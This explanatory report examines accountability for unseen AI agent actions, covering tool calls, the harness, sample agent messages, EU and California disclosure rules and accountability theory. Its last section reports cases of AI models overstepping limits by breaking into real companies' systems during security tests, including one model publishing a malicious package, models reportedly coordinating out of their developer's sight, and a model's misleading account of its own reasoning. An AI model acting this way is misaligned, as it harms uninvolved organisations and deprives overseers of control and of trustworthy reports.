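# Accountability for AI agent actions that no person sees

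## What does an AI agent do that no person sees?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software, with limited supervision. When asked about hotels in Oslo, a chatbot returns text, but an agent may search, compare prices, fill in a form and pay. Companies use agents to write code, serve customers and update records, and much of this work consists of exchanges between computers that no person reads. An action is unseen if nobody perceives it when it happens, even if a machine records it.

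Most rules on AI transparency assume an audience, so they fit badly with actions that no person sees. A disclosure rule is a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, or that AI made the content in front of them. When no person is at the receiving end, there is nobody to tell, and the European Commission said expressly in July 2026 that the EU's rule does not cover web requests, browser actions or messages between agents. Yet these actions spend money, change records and move personal data. Whether anyone can answer for them depends first on how they come about and who is in a position to notice them.

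### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer lists the available operations, the model chooses one and fills in the details, and other software runs it. That software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, holds its permissions and keeps its records.

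An agent works in a loop. The harness first sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, specifying the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a structured instruction that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The harness checks the call against any limits the developer has set and carries it out. It then sends the model a new request containing the original message, the call and the result. The model responds with either another call or a final answer, and the loop ends when the model makes no more calls or a limit is reached.

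Any restriction on what an agent may do therefore has to be built largely into the harness. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists tools, permissions and cost limits among the things developers can control there. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes the harness as the layer where an agent becomes able to act on the authority delegated to it, and where an organisation can still shape what happens before, during and after an action.

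No step in the agent's loop requires a person. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects models to tools, uses "SHOULD" clauses to recommend that a human be able to refuse any tool call, and that applications show users the inputs before sending them and log calls for audit. Its "MUST" clauses cover duties such as validating inputs and limiting how often a tool runs, so a developer can follow all of them and still show the user nothing. Developers can have good reason to show little. As Shi and DiFranzo point out, constant requests for approval tire people until they click through without reading, and an agent that needs watching at every step saves little time.

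Some actions bypass even the harness of the company that uses the agent. Anthropic can run web searches, page fetches and code on its own servers. A single request may trigger several searches before a response comes back, and the customer's application typically receives information about what ran only after it has finished.

### One trip and its hidden steps

Suppose a user types an ordinary request into a travel company's app: "Book Ana and me a weekend in Oslo, 5 to 7 March, flying from Lisbon, with a central hotel and a guided tour, for under 1,500 euros." A few minutes later, the app shows a paragraph with flight times, the name of a hotel, a harbour tour on Saturday and a total of 1,410 euros. The A2A Project's *What is A2A?*, which introduces a protocol for communication between agents, starts with a similar example, in which separate agents handle flights, hotels, tours and currency.

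The agent takes four kinds of unseen action between the sentence and the paragraph. These overlap because a model can act only by emitting a call, but they differ in what receives the call. The samples below are made up for this trip and follow formats in use in 2026.

The flight search is a tool call in its plainest form:

```
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "toolu_07", "name": "search_flights",
 "input": {"from": "LIS", "to": "OSL", "out": "2027-03-05",
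           "back": "2027-03-07", "passengers": 2}}
```

The result of a tool call returns under the same id as the call, so the model can match the two. Failed calls return results the same way. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user, so if the third attempt succeeds, the final answer may show no sign of the first two.

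To compare hotels, the agent fetches pages from an online city guide. This is a web request, a message that asks a web server for a page or tells it to change something:

```
GET /oslo/central-hotels HTTP/1.1
Host: cityguide.example
User-Agent: Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; TripAgent/2.1)
```

The last line is the user-agent string, in which software identifies itself. OpenAI, for instance, uses the name ChatGPT-User when its systems visit a web page to answer a user's question.

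The hotel in this example has no interface for software, so the agent operates its website as a person would, through browser actions:

```
{"name": "left_click", "input": {"target": {"type": "ref", "ref": "ref_31"}}}
{"name": "type", "input": {"text": "Ana Reis"}}
{"name": "key", "input": {"text": "Enter"}}
```

Anthropic's *Browser use tool* offers the model 31 such operations, and the model can send several in one batch. The label "ref_31" stands for an element on the page, here the box for a guest's name. The harness assigns these labels and keeps the list of what they refer to, and a label may stop working once the page changes. Someone who later finds only the three lines above will know that the agent clicked, typed a name and pressed Enter, but not which form it was using or what effect this had.

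The tour company runs an agent of its own, and the travel company's agent writes to it. An inter-agent message in the A2A format looks like this:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": "58", "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {"message": {"messageId": "msg-3", "role": "ROLE_USER",
   "parts": [{"text": "Harbour tour, 6 March, two adults?"}]}}}
```

The sending agent takes the role of "user", although no user wrote the message. These messages can concern serious work. For example, the sample message from Corti, a healthcare AI company, is an instruction to code a patient encounter. By design, the sender cannot see what happens after delivery. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque. The sender receives a description of the agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but learns nothing about the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

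The table lists the main actions in the trip. "Could have seen" means that the data passed through systems that party controlled, whether or not anyone there looked.

| Action | Kind | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up both travellers' stored details | Tool call | Travel company, model provider |
| Search for flights | Tool call | Travel company, model provider, flight-search service |
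| Fetch pages from the city guide | Web request | Travel company, model provider, city guide |
| Fill in and submit the hotel's form | Browser actions | Travel company; model provider, through the page text and screenshots that the harness returns; hotel, as a visitor from the travel company's network |
| Ask for a Saturday tour | Inter-agent message | Travel company, model provider, tour company |
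| Check the guides' calendar and reserve a guide | Tool calls by the tour company's agent | Tour company and the provider of its model |
| Pay, after one failed attempt | Tool call | Travel company, model provider, payment service |

The user appears in no row because this app shows only the final paragraph. Ana doesn't appear either. She is a third party, meaning someone affected by an agent that she did not build, deploy or instruct. The travel company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority, and it can see by far the most. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) states that the company running an agent generally has access to all of its outputs, while a tool's operator knows only about those that concern its own service. This access does not extend to work delegated to another company's agent. When the tour company's agent reserves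 a guide, the travel company can see no more than the hotel can.

The closing summary that the user reads is a weak substitute for any of this. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a short result can hide the decisive step, such as the choice of a nonrefundable fare. They also note that the system that acted may write the explanation, so a mistake in its actions can carry over into its account of them.

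### Unseen, unrecorded and unattributable

An AI agent's action may be unperceived, unrecorded, or impossible to trace to a particular agent and the people behind it. These conditions can occur separately, but people who complain about invisible agents often conflate them.

Nobody saw the flight search, but the travel company may have a complete record of it, with a time, an id and a link to the user's account. If a dispute arises, the company can find the call within minutes. Most of an agent's work could be like this. If so, the lack of a human observer would matter mainly because nobody was there to stop a mistake.

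Companies can choose whether to keep records, and Chan and colleagues note that a company may decide not to store its agents' inputs out of respect for users' privacy. They also point out that a company can check content without recording it, as when a messaging app's filter deletes a harmful message immediately and nobody keeps a chat log. Some cloud companies already sold language models to business customers on similar terms in 2024, though Google's "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours. If an agent books a hotel room on such terms and the guest discovers at check-in three weeks later that the booking has the wrong name, there might be no record left to examine. Even when a user watches every step as an agent fills in a form on screen, the system may not save any of it.

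Attribution fails in a different place, usually at the receiving end. The hotel's server log may show the exact second of the booking, a network address and a user-agent string. The address belongs to whoever ran the browser, which here is the travel company, not the user. Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?*, an entry in a directory of web bots, warns that a matching name in the log proves nothing by itself, because any bot can claim to be ChatGPT-User. (OpenAI has begun to sign the requests of one of its browsers cryptographically for this reason, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains.) A receptionist may well notice the booking as it arrives, but even with that observation and the log, the hotel cannot establish whether an agent made the booking or on whose behalf.

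The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Better logs at the travel company do not help a hotel that cannot tell which company to ask. A signed request lets the hotel identify the caller, but it does not preserve a record of what happened before the call.

### Why a log is not accountability

Recording an action and attributing it does not make anyone answerable for it. Scholars of AI agents borrow their definition of accountability from public administration, where Mark Bovens was trying to establish whether European institutions had an accountability deficit. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complains that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions. He defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

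Each part of Bovens's definition excludes something that people commonly call accountability. The obligation excludes a company that publishes what it likes when it likes. The forum, which may be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a superior, excludes information released to the general public. Bovens therefore denies that transparency is enough, because open records may help a forum but do not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise them. He also requires possible consequences, although some writers hold that reporting and debate suffice. In his view, the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from a non-committal supply of information. He chooses the wider word "consequences" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anybody but can still be very effective at obtaining redress.

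Under this definition, a log of the trip booking is not enough for accountability. Suppose the agent bought non-refundable tickets and Ana falls ill. The log records the purchase call, with its fare code and time, but it does not oblige the travel company to tell Ana why the agent chose that fare. She may not know that there is a log, or even that an agent made the booking. If a consumer tribunal takes her complaint, it can demand the log, ask whether anybody showed the user the fare conditions before payment, and order a refund. Only then is the accountability relationship complete. The log may be decisive evidence, but the tribunal could also reach a judgement on other evidence, and without a tribunal the log would go unused. The actor here is the travel company, since Bovens has individuals and organisations in mind and the agent is neither.

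Shi and DiFranzo, who apply Bovens to agents in the same way, tried to measure how much public descriptions of agents cover besides logs. They examined 63 research papers, technical documents and governance texts published since 2020. Thirty-seven clearly showed records of what the agent did. Six made clear at what point somebody could stop a consequential action, two described a way to undo or repair one, and only one source, which was about AI design in general rather than agents, described how a person could challenge such an action. These counts call for some caution because Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, one person did most of the coding, and a company may have a complaints procedure that it never mentions in an engineering document. Still, the wide gap between 37 and 1 is what one would expect if developers keep records mostly to find bugs.

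### The proposal to make agents visible

Much of the present debate goes back to a 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, written when agents still failed at many simple tasks. Chan and colleagues wanted governments, companies and the public to have "visibility", by which they meant information about where, why and how AI agents are used, and who uses them. They assessed three measures for increasing it.

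The first is the agent identifier, which is information sent with an action to show that an agent took it and possibly which agent. Chan and colleagues present it as a generalisation of the watermark, which is embedded in a text, image or recording. An identifier can accompany anything an agent sends out, including a request to a booking system. It could also point to details such as the agent's permissions, its safety test results and the companies behind it. If several people reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could use the identifier on the transactions to find these details and ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

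Real-time monitoring means checking actions as they happen, usually with software, so that some can be stopped. A system might hold any payment above a set amount until the user approves it, much as banks suspend an account when they suspect fraud. Because the check must be immediate, the authors expected it to work best for catching breaches of clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools.

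Activity logs are for harm that becomes apparent later. The paper's example is a hiring agent that screens applicants, interviews them and then evaluates the people it hired. Bias in such a system might show up only after years, and only across many companies, so the records would have to outlive the agent. An audit log is a log that others can use to reconstruct and judge what an agent did. Chan and colleagues proposed that both the companies that run agents and the operators of tools should keep such records, because the companies see the agent's overall behaviour and the tool operators see its effect on their own service.

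*Visibility into AI Agents* relies mostly on the companies that run agents for users, which already handle all the traffic. This leaves out anyone who downloads a model and runs an agent on private hardware. For those cases, the paper proposes relying on cloud companies, which can notice very large deployments, and on the operators of tools. For example, a bank could refuse any agent without a digital signature, according to Chan's summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI.

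The paper does not call for immediate adoption of any of this. It warns that if agents come to act for people in most areas of life, information about agents will amount to information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. Chan's summary adds that information reduces risk only if somebody has an effective process for acting on it, which is close to Bovens's point about transparency.

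## Which agent actions do disclosure rules leave out?

The EU's main disclosure rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Two of its four duties could plausibly apply to an agent's everyday work. Article 50(1) covers telling people that they are interacting with AI, and Article 50(2) covers marking what AI generates. The other two cover emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, and the labelling of deep fakes and some published texts. It was an open question until July 2026 whether either Article 50(1) or 50(2) covers a web request or a click, and a court could still overturn the official answer.

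### The two duties

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*). The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists four conditions for this duty. The system must be an AI system, its design must allow a genuine two-way exchange, it must communicate with the other party directly and not through a human intermediary, and that party must be a human being. A support worker who consults an AI before answering a customer is such an intermediary, so the provider does not have to ensure that the customer is informed.

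The duty falls on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. In the Oslo example, the travel company was the deployer. If it also built the booking agent and runs it under its own brand, it is the provider too.

Article 50(2) covers systems that generate audio, images, video or text. Their providers must mark the outputs in a form that software can read, and must make it possible to detect that AI generated or altered them. The mark need not be visible to anyone, but the provider must also offer people a way to check for it.

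The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply. Independent experts drafted the voluntary Code in a process organised by the Commission. Signatories attach digitally signed metadata wherever the file format can hold it, and they add an imperceptible watermark, a pattern embedded in the content. Plain text cannot carry metadata, and the Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) from watermarking because watermarks are too unreliable at that length. A plain-text message of a hundred words may therefore carry no mark. According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the Code's section on marking by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

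A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. This authority is a forum in Bovens's sense and can impose consequences, but the company answers to it for failing to disclose, not for what its agent did.

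### Chan's argument that actions need marks

In November 2025, while experts were drafting the Code, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, lead author of the 2024 proposal on visibility, published a legal argument for extending the marking duty to agents. *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (Chan, 2025) starts from the wording of Article 50(2), which covers systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text. Providers of these systems must mark "the outputs of the AI system". Most agents run on a language model and so generate text, which means the provision covers them. If their actions are outputs, providers must mark those too, even though a mouse click is not audio, an image, video or text.

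Article 50 does not define "output", but Article 3(1), which defines an AI system, gives examples of outputs, including "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments". Chan argues that an agent's actions fit this description. A purchase changes a bank balance and starts a delivery, and even a weather query makes a server return a response.

The examples also follow the words "such as", so the list is open. To decide what else belongs on it, Chan uses another part of the definition, which says that an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs. An output would then be anything that a system infers how to generate, including a web search or a payment. Chan concedes that this covers too much, because a language model also calculates a probability for every possible next token, and nobody would benefit from a mark on those numbers. He proposes to mark only what is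 useful and feasible to mark. Article 50(2) gives some support for the feasibility condition, since it requires providers' technical solutions to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible". It does not mention usefulness, so Chan has to derive that condition from the article's purpose, and anyone who reads the purpose more narrowly could dispute his argument.

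He also argues that many actions are text, and providers must mark synthetic text. The request for the Oslo city guide, for example, was three lines of text. This argument does not depend on the meaning of "output".

Chan considers marking practical because a web request is structured data, to which a provider could add a line such as "AI_generated: True". For browser actions, the provider could add an indicator that web pages can detect. Recipients would need to know what to look for, so providers would have to agree on a standard and publish it. Chan also interprets the demand for reliable marks as a demand for verifiable ones. A recipient should be able to check which provider made the mark and whether anyone has altered it, and digital signatures make this possible. Without these checks, someone could label real people's comments as AI-generated to discredit them.

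An appendix to the brief proposes wording for the Code that would have applied the marking commitment to video, audio and images; text, "including outgoing requests to web services"; any action taken in a web browser; and other outputs as appropriate. Signatories would have attached metadata wherever feasible, let any recipient verify it, and kept it attached to whatever their systems sent to outside platforms and tools.

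Chan acknowledges weaknesses in his proposal. Anyone who can edit a request before it is sent can delete the line, and the request will still work. Watermarks are no substitute, because requests are often short and web services expect an exact format, which a watermark might break. A platform could also receive the mark and never show it to its users.

The Code does not include his wording. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) listed agentic AI among the subjects that needed more work, and asked whether the proposed measures suited it or it needed new ones. They left questions of scope to the Commission's forthcoming guidelines. The final Code of June 2026 has no separate measure for marking agents' actions.

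### The Commission's reading

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) appeared on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply. Four paragraphs of the full text, the Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), determine how the guidelines apply to unseen actions.

Paragraph 30(iv) excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls between AI systems (including AI agents)" from the duty to inform people if the outputs are not meant to reach a person. When the travel company's agent asks the tour company's agent about Saturday, neither provider has to arrange a notice, because no person takes part in the exchange.

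Paragraph 63 explains which agent actions the marking duty covers. If an action results in AI-generated content that people can perceive, such as a published post, the provider must mark that content. The duty does not cover actions that contain no generated content or actions "not intended to be directly perceived by natural persons". The Commission's examples of the second kind are a web request and a browser action, both kinds of action that Chan wanted to include. Its example of a step without generated content is a model's reasoning. This is an odd choice, because a model's chain of thought is generated text. The lack of an intended reader would explain the exclusion better.

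In paragraph 63, the Commission asks whether an action is synthetic content. Whether the action is an output, which was Chan's main point, makes no difference. The Commission therefore reads the opening words of Article 50(2) as limiting both which systems the duty covers and what they must mark. On this reading, a system that generates text must mark that text, but the duty does not cover anything else it does.

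Chan's remaining argument is that many actions are text, and the Commission's own definition supports this. Paragraph 60 describes text as a sequence of characters or numbers that humans can read and interpret. The request for the city guide, the flight search and the message about the harbour tour all meet that description. But paragraph 67 excludes them because of the duty's purpose, which is to help humans tell AI-generated content from other content. The duty therefore does not target content that is unrelated to this purpose and that people either cannot perceive or are not meant to interpret, verify or act upon.

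Paragraph 68 applies this principle by listing the outputs that fall outside the duty: short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters, such as single words and image captions; source code, including database queries and code comments; intermediate products of closed industrial workflows; and outputs that pass only between machines. The Commission's example of the last category is agent-to-agent communication, which is excluded only if it is intended exclusively for automatic processing and only as long as no person perceives it.

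### What an agent must still disclose

Under paragraph 31 of the same guidelines, Article 50(1) covers an agent that can interact with the person instructing it, or with anyone else during its task, for example while making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating a contract. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The European Commission says this is needed for transparency about the delegation of authority and accountability for the consequences.

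A provider often cannot know in advance whom its agent will meet. It must then build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including an employee who represents a company. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting, and when it relies on the output of another AI system. Metadata alone does not satisfy Article 50(1), because a person must be able to notice the disclosure. An agent could put a label at the top of its emails. It could also present its identity in verifiable form, and the Commission mentions the EU's planned digital wallets as a way to do this.

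If the travel company's agent telephones the hotel, the receptionist should learn that the caller is an AI and that it is calling for a particular customer. Knowing about the customer gives the hotel somebody to turn to if the booking goes wrong. If the agent books the same room through the hotel's automated system, the hotel learns neither fact.

This part of paragraph 31 could well fail a legal challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and does not mention the person behind it. The Commission has therefore interpreted Article 50(1) broadly for actions that somebody sees, although it interpreted Article 50(2) narrowly for actions that nobody sees. A provider fined for failing to name its agent's principal could argue that the guidelines had added a duty to the law.

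The guidelines are not binding, and paragraph 5 states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They will still matter in practice. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, and a provider that follows them has little reason to expect a fine. But the Court could adopt Chan's reading, reject the duty to name the principal, or do both.

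### Testing the line

The table applies the guidelines to nine things an agent might do. The answers are inferences from the text, except where the Commission addresses the case directly.

| Action | Must a person be told? (Article 50(1)) | Must the output carry a mark? (Article 50(2)) | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page from a city guide | No | No | Clear |
| Delete a customer's record from a database | No | No | Clear |
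| Email a tour guide about wheelchair access | Yes | Yes, although the Code requires no watermark on short text | Clear |
| Show the user a closing summary | Yes, unless obvious | Yes, with the same allowance for short text | Clear |
| Add code and comments to a company's software | Only if the agent also converses with people | No | Clear for marking |
| Buy a ticket through an automated checkout | No, as regards the seller | No | Fairly clear |
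| Fill in a hotel form that a clerk reads | Perhaps | Probably, for sentences the model composed | Doubtful |
| "Like" a political post | Probably not | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Send another agent an offer that a person later reads | Perhaps | Perhaps | Doubtful |

The deletion clearly falls outside the marking duty, both because a database query counts as source code and because no person is meant to perceive it. The same would be true if the agent had erased every reservation the hotel held, because coverage under the guidelines depends on an action's audience, regardless of what is at stake. The closing summary to the user falls within both duties, although it is the only part of the trip that the user could already see and probably knew was the work of an AI.

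Paragraph 31 lists purchases among the tasks in which an agent may interact with people, but an agent that buys through a checkout page no employee watches does not interact with anyone. If an employee writes back with a question about the order, the agent is in a conversation and must disclose that it is an AI.

The hotel form is a harder case. The agent completes it through browser actions, which paragraph 63 lists as an example of excluded actions. But the exclusion is for actions that people are not meant to perceive directly, and a clerk will read what the agent typed. The answer probably depends on the field. A name and two dates only reproduce information that the user supplied, and paragraph 65 excludes mere reproduction of existing content. A sentence that the model wrote in the special requests box is synthetic text addressed to a human reader, and it should count as such even though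 the agent submitted it through a browser action. Whether the clerk is also "interacting" with the agent may depend on whether the clerk can reply to it. A cautious provider would have the agent identify itself in the form.

The Commission's principle and its examples lead to different answers about whether an agent's "like" must be disclosed. People don't see the click, but they see the count go up, and the click may be meant to influence them. By the reasoning of paragraph 67, this looks like something that people are meant to interpret. However, the click is a browser action, the count is a short sequence of symbols, and the platform's software generates it. A single click is also hardly a two-way exchange. The Commission lists AI bots on social networks among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, so a bot that argues with people in the comments must disclose that it is AI. That duty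 probably doesn't extend to an account that only presses "like", even ten thousand times, which leaves out an easy way of faking popularity.

The last case concerns the condition that no person perceives the exchange. Suppose the tour company's agent writes, "Harbour tour, Saturday at 11, the best views in Oslo", and the travel company's agent copies the sentence into its summary for the user. A person then reads a sentence that was meant for a machine. It makes sense for the provider of the travel company's agent to mark the summary, because the tour company can't control what the recipient displays. But read literally, the condition would also end the exclusion when an employee opens a log of messages between agents. This would disadvantage companies that review their agents' exchanges compared with those that don't, so a market surveillance authority would do better to consider what the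 sender intended at the time.

### California's narrower laws

California has separate laws for bots and for AI-generated content, and both are narrower than Article 50 in important respects. Its bot law, as passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to communicate or interact with a person online to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them into a commercial transaction or to influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. Unlike Article 50(1), which applies to providers regardless of intent, the law applies to whoever uses the bot and requires an intent to deceive.

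The bot law defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are substantially not the work of a person. Because the definition includes actions as well as posts, an account that only presses "like" could qualify. A prosecutor would still have to show that the account was interacting with another person and that its operator meant to deceive.

The California AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is closer to Article 50(2). It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a tool for detecting it. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The act does not cover text, so Chan's argument that a web request is text would not bring web requests under it. A page fetch, a database deletion or a message that only another agent reads is outside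 both laws, because it has no human audience and produces no image or sound.

### Is the exclusion sound?

The Commission's position is well supported as a reading of the law. Article 50(2) lists four kinds of content, and a click is not one of them. It also requires outputs to be detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated", a description that makes sense for a photograph but is strange for a payment. Article 50(5) requires the information to reach the people concerned no later than their first interaction or exposure. If nobody is exposed to an action, it is hard to say when the provider would have to disclose it, or to whom.

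This last point is weaker than it looks, because of how the Commission interprets exposure elsewhere in the same document. For marks, paragraph 77 places the first exposure at the moment when someone opens the detection tool to verify a piece of content. A hotel manager who investigates a strange booking three weeks later is in much the same position. Paragraph 55 also counts online platforms, researchers and authorities among the beneficiaries of marking. Machine-readable marks can be useful to them even when no person sees the marked content, because they would often use software to look for marks across large amounts of material that none of their staff will read.

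Critics of the exclusion can also appeal to the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain its aims. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025) cites recital 27, which defines transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability" as well as making people aware that they are dealing with AI. An unmarked web request is difficult to trace. But a recital can only help interpret a duty, not create one, and the Act addresses traceability elsewhere, notably through the logging duties for high-risk systems. Article 50(2) is therefore unlikely to impose a similar duty on every agent that can open a web page.

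Whether the exclusion is good policy depends on the action. Little is lost by excluding page fetches and database deletions. Nobody mistakes a deletion for human self-expression, and the database's owner needs to know which agent did it, on whose instructions and whether the data can be restored, none of which can be learned from an "AI_generated: True" label. The exclusion is harder to defend for likes, ratings and completed forms, because people rely on their results. A platform that received reliable marks could count AI-generated likes separately or remove them. The Commission could have covered such cases by asking whether people will see and rely on the result of an action, instead of whether they are meant to perceive the action directly.

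The exclusion may also come to matter more even if the law doesn't change. An agent that emails a hotel must disclose that it is an AI agent and whom it acts for. Once the hotel has its own agent, the same request can be sent from one agent to the other, and neither disclosure is required. If businesses replace correspondence with messages between agents, Article 50 will apply to a shrinking share of their dealings.

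Even so, extending the marking duty to all actions would have done less for accountability than it might seem. The European Commission states in paragraph 94 that marking concerns how content came about, not who created it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Chan had suggested that marks might include an identifier for the provider and a pseudonymous tag for the user, so that a platform could report abuse and the provider could stop the person responsible. The user tag would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 94. In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues also restrict records. They make it optional for signatories to log what their systems generate, limit such logs to the output itself, and require deletion once the log has served its purpose. These limits are reasonable protections for people who use AI to write letters, but an investigator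 would want nearly the opposite from an audit log.

A label that only identifies an action as AI-generated is also hard to enforce. Chan hopes that recipients will come to demand labels and reject whatever arrives without them, which would solve the problem that labels are easy to delete. But an unlabelled request could come from a person as well as from an agent whose operator removed the label, so a website that refused such requests would also refuse its human visitors. If websites also blocked or slowed down labelled agents, they would disadvantage only the operators honest enough to keep the label. Chan's own example of a label worth demanding is a phone call that verifiably comes from a known contact. People would want that label because it establishes who is calling, which is just as useful when the caller is human.

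## How have harmful unseen actions come to light?

People have discovered most known harm by single AI agents through records kept for another purpose, often months after the event. The largest group of cases dates from 2026, when AI companies reviewed their own security tests and found that models had broken into the systems of uninvolved organisations. Other cases came to light through a firewall alarm, an outage, a grocery order and a line of code in a published software package.

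On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later found that the models had used an internal message board to help each other without the company's knowledge. After the incident, other companies began to check whether their own models had done anything similar.

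### Claude in other organisations' systems

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In an exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine on an artificial network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran some of these tests on networks that an outside firm, Irregular, had built. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the machines online, and neither company knew.

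Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes AI models attacking real systems during tests. In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, including a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from the scanner to enter more of that company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real.

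Anthropic found all three incidents by reviewing transcripts, which contain the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found the incidents by the next day. The review covered 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in storage for about three months.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach at first had detected anything, either because they had not looked or because they had not known what to look for. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but the removal did not reveal who had uploaded it. Claude had registered the account with a free email address, and Anthropic later told the registry's team about the incident.

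Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth intrusion, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Staff discovered it in August, when they were assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and came across a set that the search had overlooked. Anthropic disclosed the intrusion in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and by then had run a much wider scan. Software filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

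By September, Anthropic had also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated in its reasoning. Researchers then restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the conduct as reckless and the reasoning as biased, and says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. The transcripts had shown what the model did within a day, but explaining why took about six more weeks, and the model's own account was misleading.

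Anthropic publicly answered for the incidents and took responsibility for the fixes, although its evaluation partner had built the faulty environment. It also signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to examine transcripts and question employees. METR can ask questions and reach its own judgement, two parts of accountability as Bovens defines it, but it cannot order anyone to compensate the companies whose systems Claude entered.

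A related case shows that the faulty network connection was not the whole problem. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

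### The same test at Meta and Google

Irregular also ran tests for Meta and Google. On 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error, as at Anthropic. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said that the model, Muse Spark, had exploited a security vulnerability. Meta told Fortune that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. In its first statements, Meta did not say when the intrusion had happened or which record had revealed it.

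At Google, the intrusions happened in May. Irregular had given its fictional target the name of a real company, and Gemini models looked for that company online. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini got into three companies' systems, one by guessing passwords and two with credentials it found in a public repository. Irregular says it notified the affected AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

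Google kept quiet because, in its view, nothing had gone wrong with the model. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, quotes Google's vice president of security engineering, Heather Adkins, as saying that "the model acted appropriately". Gemini reportedly took no information and stopped once it recognised the systems as real. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) notes that Adkins did not explain why guessing a way into a stranger's system was not misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

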